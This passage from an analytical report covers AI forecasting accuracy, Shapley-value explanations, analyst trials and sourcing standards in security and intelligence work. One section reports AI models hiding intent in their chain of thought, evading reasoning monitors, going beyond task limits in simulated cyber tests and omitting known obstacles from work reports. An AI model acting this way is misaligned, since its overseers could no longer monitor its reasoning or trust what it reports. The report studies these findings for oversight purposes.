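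*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The model had a Brier score of 0.227 (lower is better). The paper describes this as approaching expert performance, and says superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the model's score was only 9% better than that of a forecaster who knew nothing. The model was also less well calibrated than superforecasters typically are.

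*AIA Forecaster* (2025) makes a much stronger claim for a purpose-built system. It reports that the system's accuracy is indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public test with questions from prediction markets and from datasets that track world events. This means that the developers, who ran the test themselves, found no reliable difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equally good.

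Results from different tests are hard to compare. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects earlier ForecastBench scores from 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best language model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best language model on its own | 0.136 |

The ForecastBench questions were probably easier than the market questions, since superforecasters also score much better on ForecastBench than the range quoted for market questions. The 2024 models' lower score of 0.136 therefore doesn't show that they were better than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.227. The best model did better when it could see the crowd's forecast, which suggests that part of a model's accuracy can come from people.

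Claude Opus 4.5 is several releases old by late 2026, and newer models may well have closed some of the gap. But a test of this kind measures only how well a model answers questions somebody has already thought to ask, and a large part of detecting an emerging threat is thinking of the question.

Governments that use AI forecasting will get forecasts that are hard to check. When The Economist asked the think-tank RAND to try its new forecasting system on Iran, the system estimated a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. Many experts would have given a lower figure. If the regime survives, the forecast will contribute 0.04 to RAND's Brier score, which is a good result but weak evidence that 20% was right. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether the system is well calibrated.

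### How a search narrows

A warning system mainly detects the kinds of threat it was designed to detect. Mexico had 10,029 conflict deaths between August 2024 and July 2025, the sixth-highest total in the world according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). Yet it is missing from the VIEWS top ten for 2026, even though 1,200 deaths were enough for tenth place, probably because the list covers state-based conflict, which excludes fighting between gangs. That definition is sensible for studying wars, but an official who relied on the list alone would overlook one of the countries with the most conflict deaths.

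A search can also narrow because of how managers judge it. Suppose the office that tracks drone reports drops every subject that has produced no confirmed threat within a year. Its precision will rise, but it will stop looking at the subjects where a first case might appear.

The risk from incorrect warnings grows when agencies use warnings to decide where to collect more data. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), a paper in the CIA's journal, proposes that intelligence agencies carry out collection, analysis and reporting "concurrently and adaptively" rather than as separate stages. Agencies could then gather further evidence quickly after a correct warning, but they could also commit resources to an incorrect one. The proposal has no test results to show how often that would happen.

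A small example shows how the error can sustain itself. Two districts each have 100 violent incidents a month. An agency has six field researchers in the first district and four in the second, and each researcher records five incidents a month. The data show 30 incidents in the first district and 20 in the second, so the model ranks the first as more violent. The agency then moves a researcher from the second district to the first. The next month, the data show 35 and 15, and the model appears to have detected a worsening trend in the first district, although the level of violence has not changed in either.

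The agency could avoid this mistake by dividing the number of incidents by the number of researchers, which gives five incidents per researcher in both districts. That works only if someone has recorded how many researchers were in each place. The agency could also assign a few researchers at random, so that some of the data do not depend on the model's earlier warnings.

Warnings can also change the events they predict. Scognamillo worries that forecasts of unrest, whether or not they are sound, will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. The forecast will then seem correct if the crackdown provokes protests. A forecast of war that leads to successful mediation will look like a false alarm, and a model retrained on that outcome may give less warning next time.

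### What people miss

Human analysts also overlook early signs. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, lists major events that US intelligence failed to foresee, including the Iranian revolution of 1979, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The list leaves out the occasions when analysts were right, so it can't establish how often they fail. It also doesn't show that software would have done better, especially as these events had few close precedents.

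The better argument for software is the volume of material. Eddie Lee, a conflict researcher at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, told ScienceBlog that experts have excellent intuition about the regions they know, but that no expert can take in the tens of thousands of conflict events each year. An analyst who follows Nigeria closely might not notice the same tactic appearing in Mozambique. Software that compares every report could flag the similarity, and the analyst could then judge whether it matters.

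Software can also widen a search on purpose. Bokhari describes REASON, a US intelligence research programme that points analysts to relevant evidence they have not considered, including evidence against their conclusions. This would be particularly useful to an analyst who has already settled on an explanation. But it can only point to evidence that is in the collection, so it can't make up for a lack of researchers in a district.

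An organisation that wants to know whether its analysts or its software give better warnings has to test both on the same questions. Analysts would need to write down dated probabilities before the outcome is known, including for threats they dismiss. Without those records, the organisation can count the software's misses but few of the analysts'.

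## What an explanation of a ranking must show

A person who receives a ranking or a warning usually has to act before anyone can check it against events, so they have to judge it partly by the reasons behind it. Suppose a model gives a flaw a 27% chance of attack within 30 days, and an analyst asks for an explanation before taking a server offline to repair it. The analyst may want to know any of four things:

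- why the flaw scored so high
- why it ranks above another flaw
- what would change the score
- how reliable the model is for flaws of this kind

A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. Public attack code may explain the high score, but it does not explain why the flaw outranks another whose attack code is also public, or show how often attackers go on to use flaws that score 27%.

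### Dividing a score into contributions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as the standard way to explain a score built from many features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Explanation software treats the features as the players. It starts from a baseline, the model's average output for a comparison group such as all published flaws, and gives each feature a positive or negative contribution. The baseline and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

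For a model like EPSS, the natural scale for this is log-odds, the running total that a formula converts into a probability at the end. The 27% score might break down as follows:

| | Contribution | Running total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Attack code is public | +2.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Product is widely used | +1.0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Age of the flaw | −0.5 | −1.0 | 27% |

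The contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. Here the widely used product raises the probability by 20 points, from 18% to 38%. The same +1.0 added directly to the baseline would have raised the probability by only about 3 points, from 1.8% to 4.7%.

To find each contribution, the software supplies the facts to the model in different orders and records how the score changes. Leaving age aside, suppose the results are:

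| Facts supplied to the model | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 |
| Only that attack code is public | −2.0 |
| Only that the product is widely used | −3.5 |
| Both | −0.5 |

Attack code adds 2.0 if it comes first and 3.0 if it comes after the fact about the product, so its contribution is the average, 2.5. The widely used product adds 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1.0. If age lowers the total by 0.5 in any order, its contribution is −0.5. The general rule is:

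contribution of a feature = average change in the score when the software adds that feature, over every possible order of the features

Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so nobody could try them all for the 1,477 features in version 3 of EPSS. Instead, software estimates the averages from a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

The method guarantees that a feature with no effect gets a contribution of zero and that two features with identical effects get equal contributions. These guarantees hold even when the score is badly wrong, so they don't show that the score is correct.

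### What the contributions leave unanswered

To explain why one flaw outranks another, the analyst needs the breakdowns for both. Suppose a second flaw has the same baseline and the same contributions for attack code and product, but −0.8 for age. Its total is −1.3, or 21%. Age accounts for the whole difference between the two flaws, but a chart of the "top two reasons" would omit it because it is the smallest contribution for each.

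The contributions also don't show how the score would change if a fact were different. An analyst who doubts the attack code might subtract its 2.5 from −1.0 and get −3.5, or 2.9%. But when the software leaves that fact out and keeps the other two, the total is −4.0, or 1.8%. The subtraction is wrong because 2.5 is an average over different orders. The reliable method is to change the input and run the model again.

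The contributions also don't describe the causes of attacks. The +2.5 means the model raises the score when attack code is public, but deleting the code from GitHub might not stop anyone who already has a copy. Part of the contribution may reflect how the sensors work, if security companies find it easier to write detection signatures for attacks whose code they can read. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain intrusion alerts, cautions that Shapley values can support an investigator's conclusion but cannot prove that a suspect meant harm.

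Related features make the breakdown harder to read. Suppose the model has three features that nearly always occur together: public attack code, stars for that code on GitHub, and a module in a security-testing tool. The +2.5 for attack code might then be split into three contributions of about +0.8 each. A chart sorted by size would put "widely used product" first with +1.0, even though the evidence about attack code contributes two and a half times as much in total. Adding related contributions together before displaying them avoids this.

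When features are related, the explanation also depends on which version of the method is used. To withhold a fact, the software must replace it with another value. Some versions take that value from other flaws at random, which can create impossible cases, such as a flaw with no attack code but 5,000 stars for its attack code. Others avoid this by taking the value only from similar flaws, but a feature can then get credit because it tends to accompany one that the model uses. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions and found that none was best on every technical measure. Two products could therefore give different reasons for the same score from the same model.

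### Models simple enough to read

A small enough model needs no separate explanation. Under CISA's directive of June 2026, for example, an agency has three days to act on a flaw if the answer to at least three of four questions about it is yes. Anyone can see from the answers why a flaw qualified for that deadline and which answer would have changed the result.

SSVC, the decision tree that recommends an action for each flaw, is nearly as easy to follow. Koscinski and colleagues reproduce the table CISA uses to answer its mission question, which combines the importance of the affected work with the possible harm to the public. If the work is essential, the answer is "high" even when the harm would be minimal. A manager who disagrees can challenge that row of the table.

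Nobody could do the same with version 3 of EPSS, even if FIRST published the code, because each score depends on many small adjustments from 65 rounds of trees. Secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a four-question rule would be just as hard to check if its owner kept it secret. Simple kinds of model also become unreadable as they grow, and a decision tree with thousands of branches is no easier to review than EPSS.

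In a 2019 paper that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A good argument for her position is that an explanation of an opaque model is a simplified account that can differ from what the model does, as the eight versions of Shapley values illustrate. With a readable model, the reviewer examines the model that produced the score.

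The main argument for opaque models is that they may catch more attacks. In the 10,000-flaw example, the opaque model's top 500 included 60 of the attacked flaws. Suppose a readable model's top 500 includes 57. It would then leave three more attacked flaws open every month. That loss is justified only if staff who can follow the readable model's reasoning find at least three dangerous flaws that they would have missed with the opaque one. A readable rule can also be easier to evade. An attacker who knows CISA's rule could favour flaws that meet only two of the four conditions.

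An organisation can measure the first difference by running both models on its own past data, but it has to watch its staff at work to measure the second. The case for readable models is stronger when somebody has to justify a single decision to the person it affects, who may have a legal right to an explanation. It is weaker when a score only puts a long list in order and the organisation can soon see from the outcomes how well the score works.

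### Why a language model's reasons may not be its real ones

Language models that triage alerts usually produce explanations in sentences. These are easier to read than a table showing how much each factor contributed, but they are less certain to describe how the system reached its verdict.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating which tokens are likely to come next. It generates the reason for a verdict in the same way, so the reason is a plausible justification rather than a record of the calculation behind the verdict. For example, a model might close an alert because it is worded like many harmless alerts, but write that the login came from a known device because analysts often give that reason.

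An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the answer. One partial test is to change the fact it cites. If the model's stated reason for closing an alert is that the device was known, an engineer can substitute an unknown device and run the model several times. If the model still closes the alert, the device was not decisive, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

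Many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a reason added afterwards, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the working. But the model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that training a model not to write about cheating can make it hide its intent, and suggested that a second model could summarise the working for users. An analyst reading such a summary would be one step further from the process that produced the verdict.

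In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from the accompanying technical document, which describes more than 13,000 tasks. When told to alter reasoning that was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

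These results show that Astra can produce misleading reasoning, but not that it often does so in ordinary work. OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Written reasoning can still give a reader warning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cyber tasks, the model often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning before going beyond them.

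OpenAI expects the problem to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better basic training improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

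All these measurements except the institute's come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. They also mostly concern deliberate misbehaviour, whereas an analyst needs to know whether the stated reason for closing a login alert is the real one. Another finding that thezvi quotes is closer to that problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If a triage agent's log search failed and its report did not mention this, the analyst would have no reason to question the verdict.

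A reviewer can still use the model's written reasons as a list of claims to check. If the reasons mention a known device, the reviewer can look it up in the company's records, which is easier when the report names its source. This check can show that the claim is true, but not that the claim determined the verdict.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have run few experiments on how explanations and confidence displays change security analysts' decisions, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out. The strongest evidence about security staff comes from a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes how 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported:

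- 52 analysts had no AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a brief rationale, and knew how accurate its verdicts generally were.
- 59 received the emails in the agent's order, without knowing that AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's set. He marked a malicious email as harmless and attached a plausible rationale from a harmless one, then did the reverse with a harmless email.

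| Agent's verdict | Analysts who were right, with verdict and rationale | Analysts who were right, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, planted error | 54% | 83% |
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, planted error | 46% | 52% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. But when the agent called an email harmless, analysts agreed with it much more often, whether it was right or wrong. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same emails.

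Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a missed attack is. Each analyst saw 19 emails that the agent had correctly called harmless and one malicious email that it had wrongly cleared. On average, the analysts with AI judged about four more harmless emails correctly but missed 0.29 more malicious ones. They therefore did better overall unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, and security teams would often put the ratio far higher.

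Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent considers harmless. The product closes these emails automatically, which saves a lot of time. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught more than half of the attacks it had wrongly judged harmless, all of which automatic closure would miss.

The trial can't show what, if anything, the rationale contributed, because the same group received it together with the verdict and the accuracy figures. Bono estimates that seeing the agent's output accounted for 13% to 22% of the gain in productivity, and that the rest came from skipping the emails the agent classified as harmless.

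*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
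| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The gap between the two most accurate explanation styles was not statistically significant. Participants worked fastest with written reasons, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Showing what would change the verdict led to better decisions than a written reason alone, but participants needed more time and effort.

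Everyone received some explanation, so the study can't show that any style was better than none. It also doesn't separate the alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. The "trust calibration" scores come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so they don't show whether the trust was deserved. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the results as preliminary because the sample was small.

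A larger experiment did compare giving people explanations with giving them none, but it concerned fraud and other risk decisions outside computer security. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's score either alone or with one of the eight versions of Shapley values, and did not know which version they were seeing.

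No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. Three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%, and a different one raised by 52% the odds that people found the explanation clear. Standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" overstates the result, since one version raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by only 2%.

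The study also can't rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. For a typical version, the margin of error runs from 30% lower odds of a correct decision to 50% higher odds. If analysts were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from about 62% to 78% of the time with one.

Research on the general public has had similar results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even wrong ones. Explanations also had no significant effect compared with a confidence score alone.

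Telling people how uncertain a system is may help more. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews studies in which novices slowed down and relied less on a model when they understood its uncertainty. In other studies it reviews, users lost less trust after an error if the system had disclosed its uncertainty. Choosing a format is difficult, though, because intelligence analysts interpreted uncertainty inconsistently whether it was presented in words or graphics.

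### The minimum for a reviewer

A reviewer needs enough information to be able to disagree with the ranking. For the flaw that scored 27%, this would include:

- **What the score means:** a 27% chance that a sensor somewhere detects an attempted attack within 30 days, compared with a baseline of 1.8%. It does not include the harm to this company.
- **The main reasons on both sides:** public attack code and a widely used product raise the score, and the flaw's age lowers it. Related features appear as one reason, and the reviewer can check each fact.
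- **What would change the result:** without the information about attack code, the model's estimate falls to 1.8%, so it is worth checking whether the published code works.
- **What is missing:** any search that failed, any data the system lacked, and any way in which the case differs from the training data.
- **The record in similar cases:** for example, sensors detected attempts against 54 of the last 200 flaws that scored between 20% and 35%.

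The list would be similar for an alert or a warning, but the record may be short or absent, and the reviewer should also know if it is. To explain why one item outranks another, the system also has to show both items side by side.

Independent facts help a reviewer check the reasons given for a ranking. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an alert-investigation tool that displays each feature's Shapley contribution beside the feature's historical average, which is calculated without AI. If the tool attributes an alert to an unusually large data transfer, the user can compare the transfer with the average to see whether it was unusual.

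Organisations can test an explanation before relying on it by planting errors, as Microsoft did, and giving all reviewers the verdicts but only some of them the explanation. If reviewers who see the explanation accept more wrong verdicts and do no better elsewhere, it needs to change, even if they find it clear.

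## How an output is traced back to its evidence

An explanation can correctly describe how a model reached its score even when one of the model's inputs is false. The flaw in the earlier example scored 27% mainly because attack code was public. Suppose that "attack code" is an empty project posted on GitHub under the flaw's CVE number. The breakdown of the score is still accurate, because the project did raise the score. But there is no attack code, and without that input the model's estimate would be 1.8%. An analyst would have to open the project to discover this, because the explanation doesn't show it.

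Traceability makes that check possible. The need is greater with language models, which can write a persuasive account of evidence that doesn't exist.

### The evidence record

A reviewer needs an unbroken chain from the claim to the raw evidence, and from the claim to whatever people did about it. Here is a complete record for an invented threat, based on the payroll server from the first section:

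| Link in the chain | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An intruder probably has a payroll clerk's password (estimated at 70%, ranked 2nd of 35 open threats) |
| Passage or log entry | "Login accepted", clerk's account, 03:12, from an address registered abroad |
| Original source | Entry 88,214 in the payroll server's own login log |
| Date of collection | 14 September 2026; copied to a separate log store at 03:15 |
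| Transformations | Software converted the time to UK time and looked up the country in a location database dated 1 September |
| Model and version | Triage model 4.2 |
| Prompt or settings | Login prompt, revision 7; searched the previous 24 hours; escalates anything above 20% |
| Reviewer | The night analyst, who opened the log entry and phoned the clerk at 03:50 |
| Decision | The head of security operations approved disconnecting the server at 04:05 |

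The transformations are easy to overlook. Suppose the company had switched to a new remote-access service on 10 September, and the location database still assigned the service's addresses to a previous owner abroad. The log entry would be genuine and the model would have read it correctly, but the supposed intruder would be the clerk working late at home. A reviewer who saw only the log entry and the verdict could not find the mistake.

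The copy in the separate log store matters because an intruder who controls the payroll server might alter its log. The company also needs to keep the model's answer, since a second run may not reproduce it. The record should include searches that failed or returned nothing. In the ALERT-BENCH test, agents often closed alerts after empty searches, and a record of only successful searches would not have shown this.

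### Six reports, or one report six times

A record also helps a reviewer count sources correctly. In the earlier drone example, a government office had to find out whether its reports came from many witnesses or many copies of one story, a difference that can reverse a decision.

Suppose the office starts with a 10% belief that somebody is planning an attack, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each new report changes the odds as follows:

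new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if there is a plot ÷ chance of the report if there is no plot)

If a source would send such a report 60% of the time when there is a plot and 20% of the time when there isn't, the report triples the odds of a plot.

| Independent reports | Odds of a plot | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
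| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 96% |
| 6 | 729 to 9 | 99% |

This works only if the reports are independent, meaning that, whether the plot is real or false, one source's report doesn't change how likely the others are to report it. A website that copies every story will copy this one whether or not it is true, so its copy multiplies the odds by 1. Six copies of one report therefore justify a belief of only 25%.

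Suppose extra patrols would cost £300,000 and prevent a loss of £1 million if there is a plot. If the probability of a plot is 25%, the expected loss is £250,000, which is less than the patrols would cost. At 99% the expected loss is £990,000, which easily justifies them.

Most real cases are in between. Two original reports and four copies justify 50%, and a journalist who phones the electricity company before repeating the story adds some new evidence. Reports can also share a mistake without anyone copying. Six witnesses may all have seen the same police helicopter, and six runs of one language model on one document are closer to one reading than to six.

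Repetition misled officials before language models existed. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a US inquiry, called the assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion "a major intelligence failure". AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005) recounts that the commission particularly criticized the president's daily brief. It found that the brief's headlines and "drumbeat of repetition" made dramatic claims seem better corroborated than they were.

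Software can detect some copying by comparing wording and publication times, and a shared error, such as the same misspelt place name, is a strong clue. Paraphrasing and translation make copies harder to recognise, and language models do both easily. A warning should therefore give both the number of documents and the number of original sources. In the drone example, a warning that read "six documents, one known original source" would have prevented the error.

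### Evidence, assumption and judgement

US intelligence agencies have written rules for much of this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets the general standard in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. Analysts must distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. For the payroll server, the division might be:

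- **Information:** the server accepted a login to the clerk's account at 03:12 from an address that a database lists as foreign.
- **Assumption:** the database is up to date.
- **Judgement:** an intruder is likely to have the clerk's password.

A language model might easily write "a foreign login shows that the account is compromised", which merges all three and hides the assumption most likely to be wrong. Under ICD 203, analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were false. They should also, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgement. In this case, one phone call to the clerk could establish whether the assumption is true.

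The directive also assigns probabilities to words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. It separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. The distinction is useful for model scores because a score usually gives only the likelihood. The same 50% estimate may describe a coin toss, for which the evidence is excellent, or a sabotage plot known only from two anonymous messages.

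Analysts should also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones. For a ranking that changes every day, this means distinguishing changes caused by new evidence from those caused by a new model, as EPSS users had to do when version 5 replaced version 4 in June 2026.

### What US sourcing rules require

A companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. Each note identifies who produced the information, when, and how to find it. It should refer to the "most original source" that contains the information in a usable form, which guards against counting copies of the same information as separate sources.

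An endnote shows where a claim came from, but readers also need to know how good the source is. Analysts therefore describe factors such as the source's access to the facts, possible bias or deception, and the age of the information. The directive strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and which genuinely corroborate or contradict each other. For spies' reports, the first check in a set published by The Independent is whether the informant has been properly quoted "all the way along the chain".

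The agency must keep a record of sources that change or disappear, such as web pages and phone calls, for at least a year. If a report's judgements cover a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. In an emergency, analysts can send out a report before its sourcing is complete, but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days.

ICD 206, which dates from January 2015, has no specific fields for a model's version or prompt. ODNI added rules for AI in ICS 206-01, a standard signed on 2 December 2024 that covers publicly and commercially available information. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced an unpublished one from 2017 and applies to both classification models and generative AI.

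Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide to the standard, explains that analysts have to cite an AI tool much as they would a human source. The tool's training data corresponds to what the source had access to, and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. Zubic's blog post *ICS 206–01* includes a checklist of the details to cite: the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, and the model version and settings. If a commercial supplier resells data, the analyst should also give the original owner, where the data is hosted and any changes made to it, according to Pangea Research. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* adds that agencies should limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

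A performance figure describes a tool's results in a past test and may not apply in other settings. The AIDA triage system, for example, would have far lower precision in a centre where attacks are rare than it had in its test.

Treating a model as a source could also lead to double counting. If a model summarises a police report, a list of sources may contain both the summary and the report, though they are only one piece of evidence. It is safer to cite the police report for the fact and record the model under transformations.

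### How the limits of a source disappear

A careful assessment can lose its caveats when somebody shortens it, as happened in Britain before the Iraq war. In September 2002 the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which advises ministers. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* quotes at length from Lord Butler's official review of the intelligence, published in July 2004.

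In its assessments, the JIC had consistently stated that intelligence on most of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear activity was limited, and that many of its judgements were inferences. One assessment, dated 9 September, was for military planning, where it makes sense to prepare for the worst. The Iraq Inquiry records Butler's finding that the dossier's drafters used shortened versions of that assessment's precautionary judgements, ran points together and dropped caveats. The dossier did not mention the JIC's uncertainty about Iraq's stocks of nerve agent ingredients, or explicitly state that the JIC had no intelligence on where Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents.

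Small changes in wording mattered too. The dossier used "we judge" for the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff had wanted "intelligence suggests", which would have made clear that the claim came from a report and that the JIC had not established it. According to the Arms Control Association, Butler's committee concluded that the claim should not have appeared without significant clarification. After the war, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) withdrew the report behind it.

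Butler found that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence, though he did not find that they went beyond it. He also found that readers could have thought the judgements had "fuller and firmer" support than they did. He called the failure to make the limitations clear "a serious weakness", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004).

Two of the officials involved defended the dossier to the Iraq Inquiry. Sir Richard Dearlove, then head of SIS, said it reflected what they believed at the time and that such criticism was easy to write afterwards. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC, said nobody had consciously decided to leave out the limits. He thought the omission may have happened because the dossier opened with an executive summary, which was a collection of judgements with no place for a list of the intelligence.

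Butler's criticism applies even if the writers sincerely believed the evidence, because readers still need to know its limits. Scarlett's explanation is plausible, and worrying for software designers. A dashboard that shows the verdict but has no space for the quality of the evidence would remove the caveats from every warning, even if nobody intended to mislead.

After Butler's report, the JIC began putting a box on the front page of each assessment setting out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. An AI system could do the same by treating the source's limits as part of the claim, so that any summary showing the claim also shows the limits. The dossier did lasting damage, and the Inquiry concluded that it had undermined trust in government statements, particularly those based on intelligence that the public can't verify.

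### How often language models' citations hold up

A language model can fill in part of the evidence record by attaching a citation to each claim. However, the cited source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be a copy of something else. Published tests from 2025 found all three problems.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, put 800 medical questions to seven models. Their software split the answers into individual statements and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, the sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Another language model did the checking, which could introduce errors,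 though doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

The two GPT-4o figures suggest that the errors cluster. If unsupported statements occurred at random 30% of the time, only 24% of answers with four statements would be fully supported. In fact more than half of the answers were. A reviewer who finds one bad citation should therefore check the others in the same answer.

Finding the original source is a separate skill. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles, chosen because an ordinary Google search could trace them, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some links led to error pages. Others led to republished copies, which would make it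 harder to tell whether several reports are independent or copies of one.

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and give the model relevant passages before it answers. This reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate bad citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked commercial legal research tools just over 200 questions. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time.

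Some systems quote the exact passage they cite. Software can then search the stored document for the quotation and reject any answer whose quotation is missing. When Anthropic launched such a feature, Citations, in January 2025, it quoted one customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that invented sources and formatting errors had fallen from 10% to 0%. Anthropic sells the feature and chose the example, but a large improvement is believable because software can easily check whether a quotation exists.

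A genuine quotation may still not support the claim. Suppose a security notice contains the sentence "We have no evidence that attackers have used this flaw." A model could quote only the words "attackers have used this flaw" as evidence of an attack. A person would notice the problem as soon as they saw the whole sentence, so systems should display the text around a quotation.

None of these tests used security data, and they measured different things, so averaging their results would be wrong. The systems tested are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may well cite more accurately. A security team would learn more by checking 100 citations from its own system against the sources.

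### Where the chain breaks

Sometimes the person who needs to check the evidence isn't allowed to see it. ICD 206 lets analysts omit parts of an endnote to protect a secret source, and agencies remove all sourcing before publishing a report. Agencies also produce versions with less sensitive detail, called tearlines, for wider circulation (ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017)). The best available substitute is to have someone with the right clearance, who did not write the assessment, read the source and record what they found. Readers then know that someone checked the source, though they have to trust that person.

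Commercial secrecy also makes outputs harder to trace. A company that uses EPSS can trace a score to FIRST's published file, but it can't inspect the sensor reports used to train the model. A buyer with enough influence can require a supplier to keep its records and open them to an auditor. Without such an agreement, the record of an output should show where the trail ends.

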